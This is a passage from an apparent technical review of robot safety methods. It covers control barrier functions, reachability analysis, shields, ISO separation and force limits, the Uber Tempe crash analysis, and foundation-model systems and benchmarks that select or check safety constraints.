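Choosing among a few plans limits the damage a reward model can do, but the robot still carries out a dangerous plan if that plan scores highest. An older alternative is to specify constraints by hand. If engineers know that an arm must keep away from a person, they can write this as a formula and have a separate program check every command against it. Such a constraint does not trade safety against progress, and engineers can often prove that the robot will never break it. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the robot, and the constraint covers only the harm that someone wrote down.

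### Slowing down near a person

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. If $d$ is the distance between them, the remaining margin is $h=d-0.5$. An engineer limits the robot's speed towards the person, $v$, in proportion to the margin:

$$v\le\alpha h$$

With $\alpha=1$ per second, the robot may approach at 1.0 m/s when it is 1.5 metres away, but only at 0.2 m/s when it is 0.7 metres away. It never uses up the margin, because the margin shrinks at the speed $v$:

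$$\frac{dh}{dt}=-v\ge-\alpha h\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

A robot that starts 1.5 metres away and always moves as fast as the limit allows is 0.87 metres away after one second and 0.55 metres away after three. It keeps getting closer to 0.5 metres without reaching it.

The margin $h$ is a simple control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the general definition. Take a function $h$ that is positive in the interior of the safe set and zero on its boundary. It is a control barrier function if, in every state $x$, the robot has at least one command $u$ that satisfies

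$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha(h(x))$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ can now be any increasing function that is zero at zero. They prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, a controller whose commands always satisfy this inequality keeps the robot in the safe set for ever, provided it starts there. Some earlier methods required that the margin never shrink, which would stop the robot from approaching the person even from across the room.

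A safety filter enforces the inequality on whatever the policy proposes. It replaces the policy's command $u_\pi$ with the closest permitted one:

$$u^*=\arg\min_u\|u-u_\pi\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha(h(x))$$

Suppose the robot is 0.7 metres from the person, and the policy outputs a velocity of 0.7 m/s towards them and 0.7 m/s sideways. The filter cuts the speed towards the person to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The proof holds even if the policy is a neural network trained on a faulty reward, because it depends only on the commands that reach the motors.

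### What the proof assumes

The calculation above assumes that the person stands still. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the margin shrinks at $v+1.6$, so the robot must keep $v\le\alpha h-1.6$. At 1.5 metres, $v$ can be at most −0.6 m/s, so the robot has to back away. At 0.5 metres, it has to back away at 1.6 m/s or faster. An arm bolted to a counter soon runs out of room. Then no command satisfies the inequality, $h$ is not a barrier function, and the theorem doesn't apply.

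The brakes matter too. A larger $\alpha$ lets the robot work at full speed for longer and makes it slow down later. With $\alpha=10$, an arm moving at 1 m/s doesn't have to slow down until only 0.1 metres of margin remain. If it can brake at 2.5 m/s², it needs 0.2 metres to stop, so it ends up 0.4 metres from the person. Ames and colleagues solve this by building the barrier function from an evasive manoeuvre. The new $h$ is the smallest margin that the robot would reach if it started the manoeuvre now. For braking at a rate $a$, this gives

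$$h=d-0.5-\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

and an arm moving at 1 m/s has to start braking 0.7 metres from the person. They also give a version for commands that set acceleration instead of speed, as is common in robots. It requires parameters that suit the robot's speed and distance at the start.

Small errors in the model of the robot's motion lead to only limited violations of the constraint. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a robot subject to disturbances stays within a slightly enlarged version of the safe set. In the example with $\alpha=1$, if the arm never moves more than 0.05 m/s faster than commanded, it can come at most 5 centimetres too close.

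Sensor errors can be worse. Suppose the sensor overstates every distance by 0.3 metres. The filter then enforces

$$v\le\alpha\big((d+0.3)-0.5\big)=\alpha(d-0.2)$$

The proof still holds for the measured distance, which never falls below 0.5 metres, but the actual distance falls to 0.2 metres. Ames and colleagues point out that a barrier function pushes a robot back if noise carries it out of the safe set, but that doesn't help here because the measurements never show the robot leaving. If engineers know that the error is at most 0.3 metres, they can set the boundary at 0.8 metres. The guarantee then depends on that error limit, which usually comes from testing. It also fails if someone deliberately causes false sensor readings. *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes how spoofing attacks on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with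 laser light, can impair a robot's detection of obstacles.

### Computing the unsafe set

Someone has to find a suitable function $h$, and *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes doing this analytically as generally difficult. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the standard way of working back from the failure set to the unsafe set, computes one instead. The engineer supplies the failure set, a model of the robot's motion, and limits on the disturbances.

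The method starts with a function $\ell(x)$, usually the distance to the failure set, which is zero or negative once failure has occurred. It then treats control as a game. The robot tries to keep its smallest distance over the whole run as large as possible, and the disturbance tries to make it as small as possible. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) defines the value of this game, which in the notation used earlier for the unsafe set is

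$$V(x,t)=\min_{w}\,\max_{\pi}\Big[\text{smallest }\ell\big(x_{\pi,w}(s)\big)\text{ for }t\le s\le T\Big]$$

where $w$ is the disturbance, $\pi$ the control policy and $T$ the end of the period under analysis. The states with $V\le0$ form the unsafe set. Everywhere else, the winning moves in the game give the robot a policy for staying safe.

A program can solve the game backwards, one time step at a time. For example, a trolley is rolling towards a wall at 3 m/s. Its speed stays constant during each second, and braking then reduces it by 1 m/s. The first pass puts the trolley in the unsafe set if the wall is within 3 metres. The second adds the next second's 2 metres of travel, which extends the limit to 5 metres. The third extends it to 6, and further passes change nothing. If a wet floor might reduce the braking to 0.5 m/s per second, the worst-case limit is $3+2.5+2+1.5+1+0.5=10.5$ metres.

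The guarantee covers every disturbance within the stated limits, but only over the period analysed. If the computation had stopped after two passes, it would have classified a trolley 5.5 metres from the wall as safe, although the trolley hits the wall in the third second. The guarantee also requires an accurate model and exact knowledge of the state.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains that the standard method divides the state space into a grid, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The trolley has two dimensions, distance and speed, so 100 grid points along each give 10,000 states. An arm with six joints has an angle and a speed for each, which gives $100^{12}=10^{24}$ states, not counting the person or the soup. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, describes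 applying it directly as intractable in most cases. Approximating $V$ with a neural network makes larger problems manageable, but the network's errors can then affect the unsafe set.

### Shields for task-level rules

Distance and speed can't express a rule such as turning off the burner before leaving the stove. Linear temporal logic can, because it combines yes-or-no facts with words such as "always" and "until". With $\mathbf G$ for "at every moment", the rule is

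$$\mathbf G\,(\text{robot away from stove}\rightarrow\text{burner off})$$

In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) write similar rules for robot planning problems. One prohibits ever placing a block on a fragile block. Others prohibit overloading a ferry, or require a worker to tighten the nuts on a foundation before the nuts higher up.

A shield is a program that blocks actions that could lead to breaking such a rule. To build one, engineers make a simplified model of the environment that contains only the facts that matter for the rule. The program removes every state in which the rule is already broken. It then removes any state in which every available action could lead to a removed state, and repeats this step until no more states need removing. While the robot works, the shield permits only actions that are sure to lead to a remaining state.

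Suppose the robot must also reach its charging dock before its battery runs out, and each action uses one unit of charge. With the burner on, it needs one action to turn the burner off and another to drive to the dock, so with only one unit left it has to break one of the two rules. Lighting the burner also uses a unit, so the shield forbids lighting it with fewer than three units left. The shield computes this restriction from the two rules, so nobody has to write it by hand.

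*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced this method for robots and programs that learn by trial and error. A shield depends only on the rule, the simplified model and the actions it observes, so it works however complicated the learning algorithm is. In the paper's experiments, shielded learners performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better. The main drawback, according to the paper, is that a shield needs a model of which actions are unsafe and when.

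In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) relax this requirement with a shield that needs only a range for each probability in the model. For example, if turning the knob fails to put out the burner between 0.5% and 2% of the time, the shield uses whichever figure is worse for safety. They prove that every policy the shield allows satisfies the rule with at least the required probability, and that the shield allows every policy that does so. Sampling can supply the ranges, but with a small chance that a true probability lies outside its range. The shield also needs correct information about whether the burner is on. If a camera network reports this wrongly, the robot can leave a lit stove without the shield detecting a violation.

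### Separation and force limits in factories

Factories use hand-specified constraints every day. The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. ISO revised its second part, which covers complete robot installations, in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the 2011 edition did not cover robots that work alongside people, and a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, covered them from 2016. The new edition incorporates most of that specification's requirements, including two ways of protecting a worker who shares a space with a moving robot.

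The first, speed and separation monitoring, requires that the robot can always stop before it reaches the worker. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula for the minimum distance from ISO/TS 15066:

$$S_p=S_h+S_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r$$

Here $S_h$ is how far the person can walk before the robot stops. $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it reacts, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ allows for the person's reach, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

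*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a $C$ of 0.25 metres. An arm moving at 1 m/s then takes 0.55 seconds to react and stop. In that time the person can walk 0.88 metres, and the arm covers 0.15 metres before braking and 0.20 metres while braking. Adding $C$ brings the required distance to 1.48 metres. When the person is 0.7 metres away, the arm may move at about 0.25 m/s, and at 0.49 metres it must stand still. These limits are close to those in the barrier example, but they also allow for a person who walks straight at the robot.

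The formula accounts for sensor error through $Z_d$. If the engineers know about the 0.3-metre error, they set $Z_d$ to 0.3 metres, and the permitted speed at a measured distance of 1.5 metres falls from about 1.0 to 0.75 m/s.

Some installations use a simpler version. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner and an outer zone. The robot stops if someone enters the inner zone and works at normal speed when the outer zone is clear. When someone is in the outer zone but not the inner one, the robot's speed increases linearly with distance, which has the same form as the limit $v\le\alpha h$.

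The second method, power and force limiting, permits contact as long as it is too gentle to injure. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the resulting speed limit:

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt k}\sqrt{\frac1{m_r}+\frac1{m_h}}$$

$F_{\max}$ is the largest acceptable force on a part of the body, and $k$ is the stiffness of that part. The effective masses of the robot and the body part are $m_r$ and $m_h$. For example, with a limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, a robot mass of 10 kg and a hand of 0.6 kg, the robot may move at up to about 0.73 m/s. If the hand is trapped against a table and can't recoil, the formula treats its mass as infinite, and the limit falls to about 0.17 m/s.

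Neither formula contains the temperature of the soup. ISO makes a similar point when it compares a robot handling a hot metal bolt with one handling a box of paper tissues, and it avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be safe for collaboration. The standard also applies only to workplaces with adult workers. ISO (2025) excludes household consumer products, service robots to which the public has access, and hazards that arise when an arm moves about on a mobile platform, so it does not cover the robot in the kitchen.

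These rules also assume that stopping is safe and takes a predictable time. An arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on the policy that keeps it balanced and on where it is in its stride. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s, every extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 16 centimetres to the required distance. This distance could be calculated only from the longest stopping times measured, so it is only as reliable as those tests.

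### Hazards missing from the list

A rule protects only against the hazard it describes. ISO says in the introduction to its standard that it cannot list all the significant hazards of robot applications because the applications vary so much. This leaves a much larger gap for household robots than for factory robots, where an engineer can study one robot doing one job. Sinha and colleagues mention a robot that mixes bleach with ammonia because someone told it to clean the kitchen, and one that hands uncut blueberries to a one-year-old. Either robot could do this while obeying limits on distance, speed and force.

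Exceptions make the list of rules even longer. Sinha and colleagues point out that turning off a building's electricity is safe during scheduled maintenance. A rule that always forbids it would stop a robot from helping with repairs, while a rule with an exception for maintenance requires the robot to know the schedule.

### The cost of caution

A rule based on the worst case also restricts the robot when nothing dangerous is happening. Parma and colleagues measured how much this can reduce a robot's output by simulating an arm that carried objects round a fixed circuit for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements had been recorded. With a standard separation filter, which could slow the arm but not change its path, the arm completed 41 laps, and its average speed setting was 15% of normal. With a barrier-function filter that could also push the arm off its path, it completed 994 laps.

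The standard filter's caution comes largely from its assumption that the person keeps walking towards the robot at constant speed. The barrier function uses the person's measured acceleration, so it doesn't have to stop the arm for someone who is already turning away, but safety then depends on measuring acceleration correctly, with an allowance in $C$ for sudden changes. The faster arm also strayed far from its path, and in a real factory it could have hit a wall or confused the worker. A third controller, which could slow down as well as make limited detours, reduced the average deviation by 63% but completed fewer laps. The recorded person couldn't react to the arm. A real worker might have stepped aside and let it finish, so the difference could be smaller in practice.

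A safety rule that is too crude can also stop a robot from completing its task. In the drawer experiments, the rule against moving any other object was easy to write and check, but training on it eliminated most of the successes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* shows that constraints don't always hurt performance. If a shield removes only actions that would have led to failure anyway, the robot makes fewer mistakes while learning and may do better at the task.

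### Rules that conflict

Two sensible rules can be impossible to follow together. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people and 0.5 metres from a hot stove. If a person steps into its path and leaves a gap of 0.9 metres between themselves and the stove, no position in the gap satisfies both rules. A single rule can also be impossible to follow if it requires harder braking than the motors can deliver. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study filters in which such conflicts leave no permitted command in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For some simple systems, they can identify in advance the states in which a permitted command always exists, but a robot working in a kitchen is not one of those systems.

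Engineers therefore need a further rule for what to do when the filter finds no answer. In Parma and colleagues' system, the arm brakes as hard as its motors allow. That is sensible when the arm is carrying a metal part, but if it is carrying a full pot of soup, hard braking may spill the soup on the person the system is meant to protect. Conflicts between safety and the task are easier to settle. Ames and colleagues describe a controller that must always satisfy the safety condition, however much task performance suffers, so no amount of progress on the task can offset a violation.

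A filter can also keep the robot safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. Suppose a person stands exactly between the pot and the table, and the policy always heads straight for the table. The filter reduces the robot's speed towards the person but does not steer it sideways, so the robot almost stops just over half a metre away. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that filters can cause such standstills, as well as endless loops, even when the original controller would reach its goal from every starting point.

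### Rules that depend on recognition

A laser scanner can stop a robot when anything enters a zone, without identifying what it is. This is robust, but the robot also stops for every passing trolley. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* proposes distinguishing people from machines to avoid such interruptions. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses neural networks to locate people, so that the robot can work at the highest speed the rules permit. Both approaches raise productivity by relying on recognition, and if the network in the second misses a hand, the robot is allowed to move at full speed next to it.

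The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how written rules can turn unstable object recognition into a fatal error. A test car from Uber's self-driving division hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did.

The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. Steady braking at less than 2 m/s² would have stopped it in time. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then several times as one or the other, and finally as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. One rule made the software ignore her earlier positions when predicting her path each time the classification changed. Another rule treated unknown objects as stationary. When the software classified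 her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to predict movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car's. It therefore tracked her for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross in front of the car.

### A rule that held back the brakes

At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that the pedestrian was in the car's path and that the car could no longer steer round her. It didn't brake then because Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, for any emergency that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator could take over. According to the NTSB, Uber added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. That concern was reasonable, since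 a car that brakes hard unnecessarily can cause a crash behind it. But the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began, and she had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before the crash.

When the delay ended, another rule took effect. If braking within the programmed limits could no longer prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to make the collision less severe. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

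The speeds in the NTSB's report give a rough estimate of the delay's effect. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from the start of the emergency and the brakes had responded instantly, it would have hit her at about 28 km/h. But the software also limited how quickly braking could increase, and with that limit the car would still have been travelling at more than 50 km/h. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped only a little. The car had already lost most of the time in which it could have stopped, because its rules discarded her earlier positions.

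The NTSB also criticised Uber's inadequate safety culture and poor supervision of operators. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as the software's limits allowed even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Investigators could trace the car's behaviour to particular rules, and programmers could rewrite them. By contrast, the correction for Robometer's confusion of two drawers worked around the error without removing it from the model.

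## Foundation models that choose constraints and controllers that enforce them

Foundation models are large networks trained on broad collections of text and images, which cover far more hazards than any hand-written list of rules. Several research groups therefore use a learned model to decide what is dangerous in the scene and a separate mechanism to keep the robot away from it. How much of a safety guarantee remains depends on how much of that mechanism is also learned.

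### Labels for the objects on a table

Saxena, Kroemer and Bajcsy's *Vision-Language Guided Safe Dynamic Manipulation via Object-Centric Transformers* presents VLTSafe, a system for a task that easily goes wrong. A robot arm must quickly pull a cereal box out from under another box on a cluttered table and put it down at the far end.

Before the arm moves, OpenAI's GPT-4o receives a photograph of the scene and a description of the task. It gives each object one of four labels: no contact, soft contact, any contact, or do not move over. A mug typically gets the first label and a plush toy the third, while the last is meant for things like laptops. GPT-4o also chooses between two places to put the box. The questions are multiple choice because each label has to correspond to a formula that engineers wrote beforehand. For "no contact" with a cup, the formula is

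$$g=\|x_{\text{gripper}}-x_{\text{cup}}\|-\epsilon$$

which stays positive as long as the gripper is more than $\epsilon$ away from the cup.

A neural network then moves the arm under these labels. Its training objective, called reach-avoid, scores a run by its worst moment instead of adding up points:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\,\max_{t\ge0}\,\min\Big\{\ell\big(x_\pi(t)\big),\;\min_{\tau\le t}g\big(x_\pi(\tau)\big)\Big\}$$

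Here $x_\pi(t)$ is the state at time $t$ under policy $\pi$, $\ell$ is positive when the box is where it should be, and $g$ is now the smallest of all the safety margins. Suppose the arm puts the box well inside the goal region, with $\ell=0.2$, but comes a centimetre too close to the mug on the way, with $g=-0.01$. The run's value is −0.01, and placing the box better cannot raise it.

Saxena and colleagues trained the policy in simulation with six objects and random labels, so that one policy could handle any combination. In tests of the same kind, it finished the task safely in 78.5% of runs, compared with 40.5% for a simpler network of about the same size. It shifted the upper box too far in 11.5% of runs, and its violation rate for the other objects was 4%. A policy trained and tested with "no contact" on every object finished safely in 95.5% of runs, but its success rate fell by 29%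 when the number of objects doubled to 12.

The labels in this experiment came from the experimental setup rather than from GPT-4o, so these percentages measure how well the labels were obeyed. They don't measure whether GPT-4o labels objects correctly. The evidence for that comes from demonstrations on a real arm. In one of them, with eight objects on the table, the arm brushed against a plush toy, as the toy's label allowed, rose over a bowl, and set the box down on a loofah and a ball, away from a porcelain mug.

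Given the 95.5% figure, "no contact" seems a sensible default label for any object the vision-language model is unsure about. In uncluttered scenes, this default might hinder the robot very little. But GPT-4o labels the scene only once, at the start, so a glass that someone puts on the table halfway through would have no label.

An exact solution of the reach-avoid problem would guarantee safety from every state with a positive value. VLTSafe approximates the solution by reinforcement learning in a simulator and relies on a camera to track the objects, so the evidence for its safety comes from tests, not a proof. Saxena and colleagues mention a related design that enforces the constraints with barrier functions, which can make a proof possible. However, someone must design a barrier function for each type of constraint, and the proof holds only if the object positions are correct.

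### A written store of safety rules

Four labels cannot express much of what people know about safety. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a list of safety rules written as ordinary sentences, called the Constraint Space. The main test uses 93 rules for tabletop work in homes, kitchens, offices and laboratories.

Only a few of the rules apply to any one scene, so the system has to select them. A vision-language model describes the camera image in words, and a text encoder turns the description and the task into one vector and each rule into another. One small network maps rule $i$ to a point $x_i$. A second maps the scene to a boundary, given by a vector $w$ and a number $b$. A rule counts as applicable if its point lies on the positive side of the boundary:

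$$d_i=\frac{x_i\cdot w+b}{\|w\|}>0$$

Selecting rules by similarity of meaning would be simpler but can select rules that don't apply. For example, a rule about knives and children resembles every scene with a knife, including those without a child.

On 150 new combinations of task and scene, this learned method found only 37.5% of the applicable rules, and 40.2% of the rules it selected were applicable. It chose exactly the right set four times. It still did clearly better than choosing the same number of rules by similarity, which found 24.3% of the applicable rules and never chose exactly the right set.

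A second model, the Safety Inspector, therefore checks every plan before the robot moves. This fine-tuned vision-language model receives the image, the task, the selected rules and the plan. It either passes the plan or returns a corrected list of rules and its own plan. If the plan fails, the planner (GPT-5.5) writes a new one from the corrected rules, and the Inspector checks that one too. The robot never carries out the Inspector's own plan. After three failed inspections, the system calls a person.

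The Inspector performed much better than the rule selector. On 390 test cases from 30 new scenes, the largest of three versions gave the right verdict 97.7% of the time and the smallest 90.0%. All three recovered about 98% of the relevant rules missing from their input. Their complete corrections matched the expected answer in at most 67.1% of cases.

The accuracy of the Inspector's verdicts reflects both rejections of safe plans and approvals of unsafe ones, but only the second error can hurt anyone. Replanning also gives the Inspector several chances to approve an unsafe plan. If it wrongly approved 5% of unsafe plans, and the planner produced three unsafe plans in a row, the probability of one being approved would be $1-0.95^3\approx14\%$, assuming the errors are independent.

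The store grows from these corrections. GPT-5.5 reviews each one, and those it approves become training examples for both the rule selector and the Inspector. The procedure adds any new rules in the approved corrections to the list but never removes rules, so a bad rule that passes review stays until a person removes it. GPT-5.5 also describes the scenes and writes the plans, so if it misses a hazard when planning, it may also miss it when reviewing.

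To see whether the system improves with use, Wu and colleagues started it without any training and gave it 50 scenes in five groups of ten. Human reviewers judged the final plan both safe and complete in three scenes of the first group, and in four, two, two and five scenes of the later groups. The groups differed in difficulty and had only ten scenes each, so this is weak evidence of improvement. On a real robot, the added rules had the intended effect in two examples. In one, the robot moved scissors out of the way before fetching a roll of tape.

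The remaining guarantee is procedural: the robot carries out only plans that the Inspector has passed. Wu and colleagues say that their system does not replace collision avoidance, motion-level safety control or formal verification. Its advantage over any reward model is that people can read the list of rules, notice that one is missing and add it. *SafeMind* (2025) also stores the reason for each rule, for example that water can short-circuit electronic devices, and checks the task, the plan and the individual actions against the rules.

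Other designs enforce written rules more strictly. Safety Chip, which Wu and colleagues describe as earlier work, translates rules from everyday language into temporal logic and blocks any proposed action that would break them. This keeps a logical guarantee like a shield's, provided the translation is faithful and the robot's information is correct. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists a counterpart for motion called CORE, which marks unsafe regions in the camera's view and filters motor commands.

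### Safety filters inside a learned world model

Some harms are easy to recognise but very hard to put into a rule. For example, anyone can see from a photograph that sweets have spilled from an open bag onto a table, but writing equations for every sweet would be impractical. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy use such judgements to build what they call a latent safety filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*.

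The filter works inside a world model, the kind of learned simulator described earlier, which compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$, and predicts the next latent state $z'$ for any action $a$. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to be negative for failures. The filter then computes a value for each latent state:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

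Repeating this calculation works backwards from the failures, as in the trolley example, but uses the world model's predictions instead of equations of motion. The states with negative $V$ form the unsafe set.

While the robot runs, the filter predicts the state that each proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise a safety policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest value. In the hardware experiments, the latent state has 98,304 numbers, far too many for the grid that exact reachability methods use, so a neural network learns $V$ from imagined runs.

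In one simulated test, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it could touch and tilt but not topple. In a recorded run that failed, $V$ turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the failure classifier reacted only at step 28, when they had fallen over. The researchers compared four systems over 50 runs each. The systems in the second and third rows use a filter that estimates the probability of a violation and blocks actions for which it exceeds a set limit.

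| System | Safe success | Toppled a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with a penalty for toppling | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Probability filter, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Probability filter, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter was the best of the four, and still let the arm topple a block in one run out of five.

The hardware test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. For training, the team recorded 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 in which the arm lifted the bag without spilling, and 150 in which it spilled. To get an unsafe policy to test, they sealed the bag and demonstrated lifting it by its closed end, which spills the sweets when the bag is open. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it, and in three of those four only a single Skittle fell out. A good policy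 worked as well with the filter as without it. The filter also stopped a person who was steering the arm from yanking the bag upwards, and slowed the person down when they swung it from side to side.

### Bags that look alike and move differently

The team next replayed a recorded movement known to cause a spill, this time with objects that were new to the filter. The filter prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer and feel more like paper. For one of these bags, it began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it.

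The researchers' explanation is that the image encoder, trained on a very large collection of pictures, recognises that different bags of sweets are similar. But the part of the world model that predicts movement had learned only from Skittles bags. If that is right, a robot can recognise an object correctly and still misjudge when it is too late to save it. A test that varies only colours and backgrounds would not reveal the problem.

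A gap in the training data can also make a filter too cautious. In a simpler test with a simulated car, the team trained a world model on data without any right turns. The filter then classed a state as unsafe if avoiding the obstacle required turning right. With complete data, the filter closely matched the exact unsafe set, which is known for this car, and wrongly classed only 0.3% of states as safe. But its safety policy avoided the obstacle from only 240 of 250 starting states, while the exact controller can do so from all 250.

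According to Nakamura and colleagues, even if every part were perfect, the filter would assure only that the robot tries its hardest to avoid failure in its own representation of the world. The version they built has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can each be wrong. Like the simulators people use to judge imagined behaviour, the world model needs some training data that includes failures.

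Later work addresses these limits one at a time. The original filter needs a new value function for each new constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) trains a single filter that takes the constraint as an image, so a user can specify what to avoid while the robot is in use. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the method to a walking Unitree G1 humanoid and runs the filter on an external graphics card.

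The hardest problem is a world model that makes wrong predictions with no sign of uncertainty. Cao and Bansal demonstrate this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that enters a slippery region, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. An earlier filter runs several prediction networks and warns when their predictions disagree. In this test the disagreement stayed low, presumably because all the networks were trained on the same dry-road data, and the car crashed.

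Cao and Bansal's correction, mentioned earlier, relies on the measured prediction error instead. Recent gaps between the predicted latent states and those inferred from new camera images set a radius $q$, and the filter uses the worst value within that radius of its next prediction $\hat z$:

$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le q}V(z)$$

On the slippery patch the errors grew, the radius grew with them, and the filter steered away early enough to miss the obstacle.

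They also prove a bound on how often the error exceeds the radius. In a run of $T$ steps, with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of such steps is at most

$$\alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how fast the radius adapts and the $\alpha$ terms are error rates that the designer chooses. With $\alpha=\alpha_{\text{traj}}=\lambda=0.1$ and a run of 100 steps, the bound is 0.3. The world model may then be further off than the filter allows for in 30 of the 100 steps, and one badly timed step is enough for a spill. The proof also assumes that the new run is statistically like the runs used for calibration, which a newly wet floor could make false.

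A guarantee about the real robot is possible under a stronger assumption. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* cites a 2025 proof that a barrier function in the latent space keeps the real system safe if the function maintains a margin proportional to the world model's prediction error. To use this result, engineers would need a reliable upper bound on that error, including for bags the robot has never handled.

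### Dangers that the instruction leaves out

In every one of these designs, the controller can at best guarantee that the robot obeys the constraint it received. It cannot guarantee that this was the right constraint. The two ways of going wrong add up:

$$P(\text{harm})\le P(\text{constraint wrong or missing})+P(\text{robot breaks the constraint it received})$$

A perfect controller removes only the second term. Suppose four rules apply to a scene and a model finds each one independently with 98% probability. It finds all four in about 92% of scenes. In the other 8%, the robot works without at least one rule it needs, however good the controller is.

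*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks. It is the largest test of whether language models take account of dangers nobody has spelled out. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can leave the knife on the table or shut it in a drawer. Both plans complete the task, but only the second is safe.

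A program checks the plans. Each task lists the objects, facts and available actions in a formal language, and some actions have a danger condition. For example, putting the knife on the table adds one to a danger counter if the fact "child near table" holds. The language model is given that fact but not the condition. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with the counter still at zero. Unlike a language model used as a judge, the program always gives the same plan the same verdict.

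The main results cover 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Five models produced a working plan for more than 90% of these tasks. The share of their working plans that were safe ranged from 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81.4% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to find a working plan for only 0.4% of the tasks but produced a dangerous one for more than 28%.

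A weak planner might look unsafe simply because its plans don't work. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues also ran the broken plans, artificially meeting the preconditions of each action, and recorded whether they triggered a danger. If $F$ is the share of tasks with a working plan and $I$ the share whose plan avoids danger in this sense, the share of tasks solved safely is close to

$$S\approx F\times I$$

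Larger models complete more tasks safely mainly because they complete more tasks overall. Among the 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size raised $F$ by 26.8 percentage points on average and $I$ by only 4.5. Between the smallest Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, and the largest, with 405 billion, $F$ rose from 0.5% to 52.5% and $I$ from 41.4% to 52.0%. The product of the two rose from 0.2% to about 27%, and it would still have reached about 22% if $I$ had not improved.

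Size is evidently not the only thing that matters. Three proprietary reasoning models had an $I$ between 71% and 81%, while every other model was below 57%, including open models that reason at length before answering. The difference probably comes from how the companies trained those three models, but they have not published enough detail to identify the cause. Zhang and colleagues tested the proprietary models in November 2025, so the results don't cover newer ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

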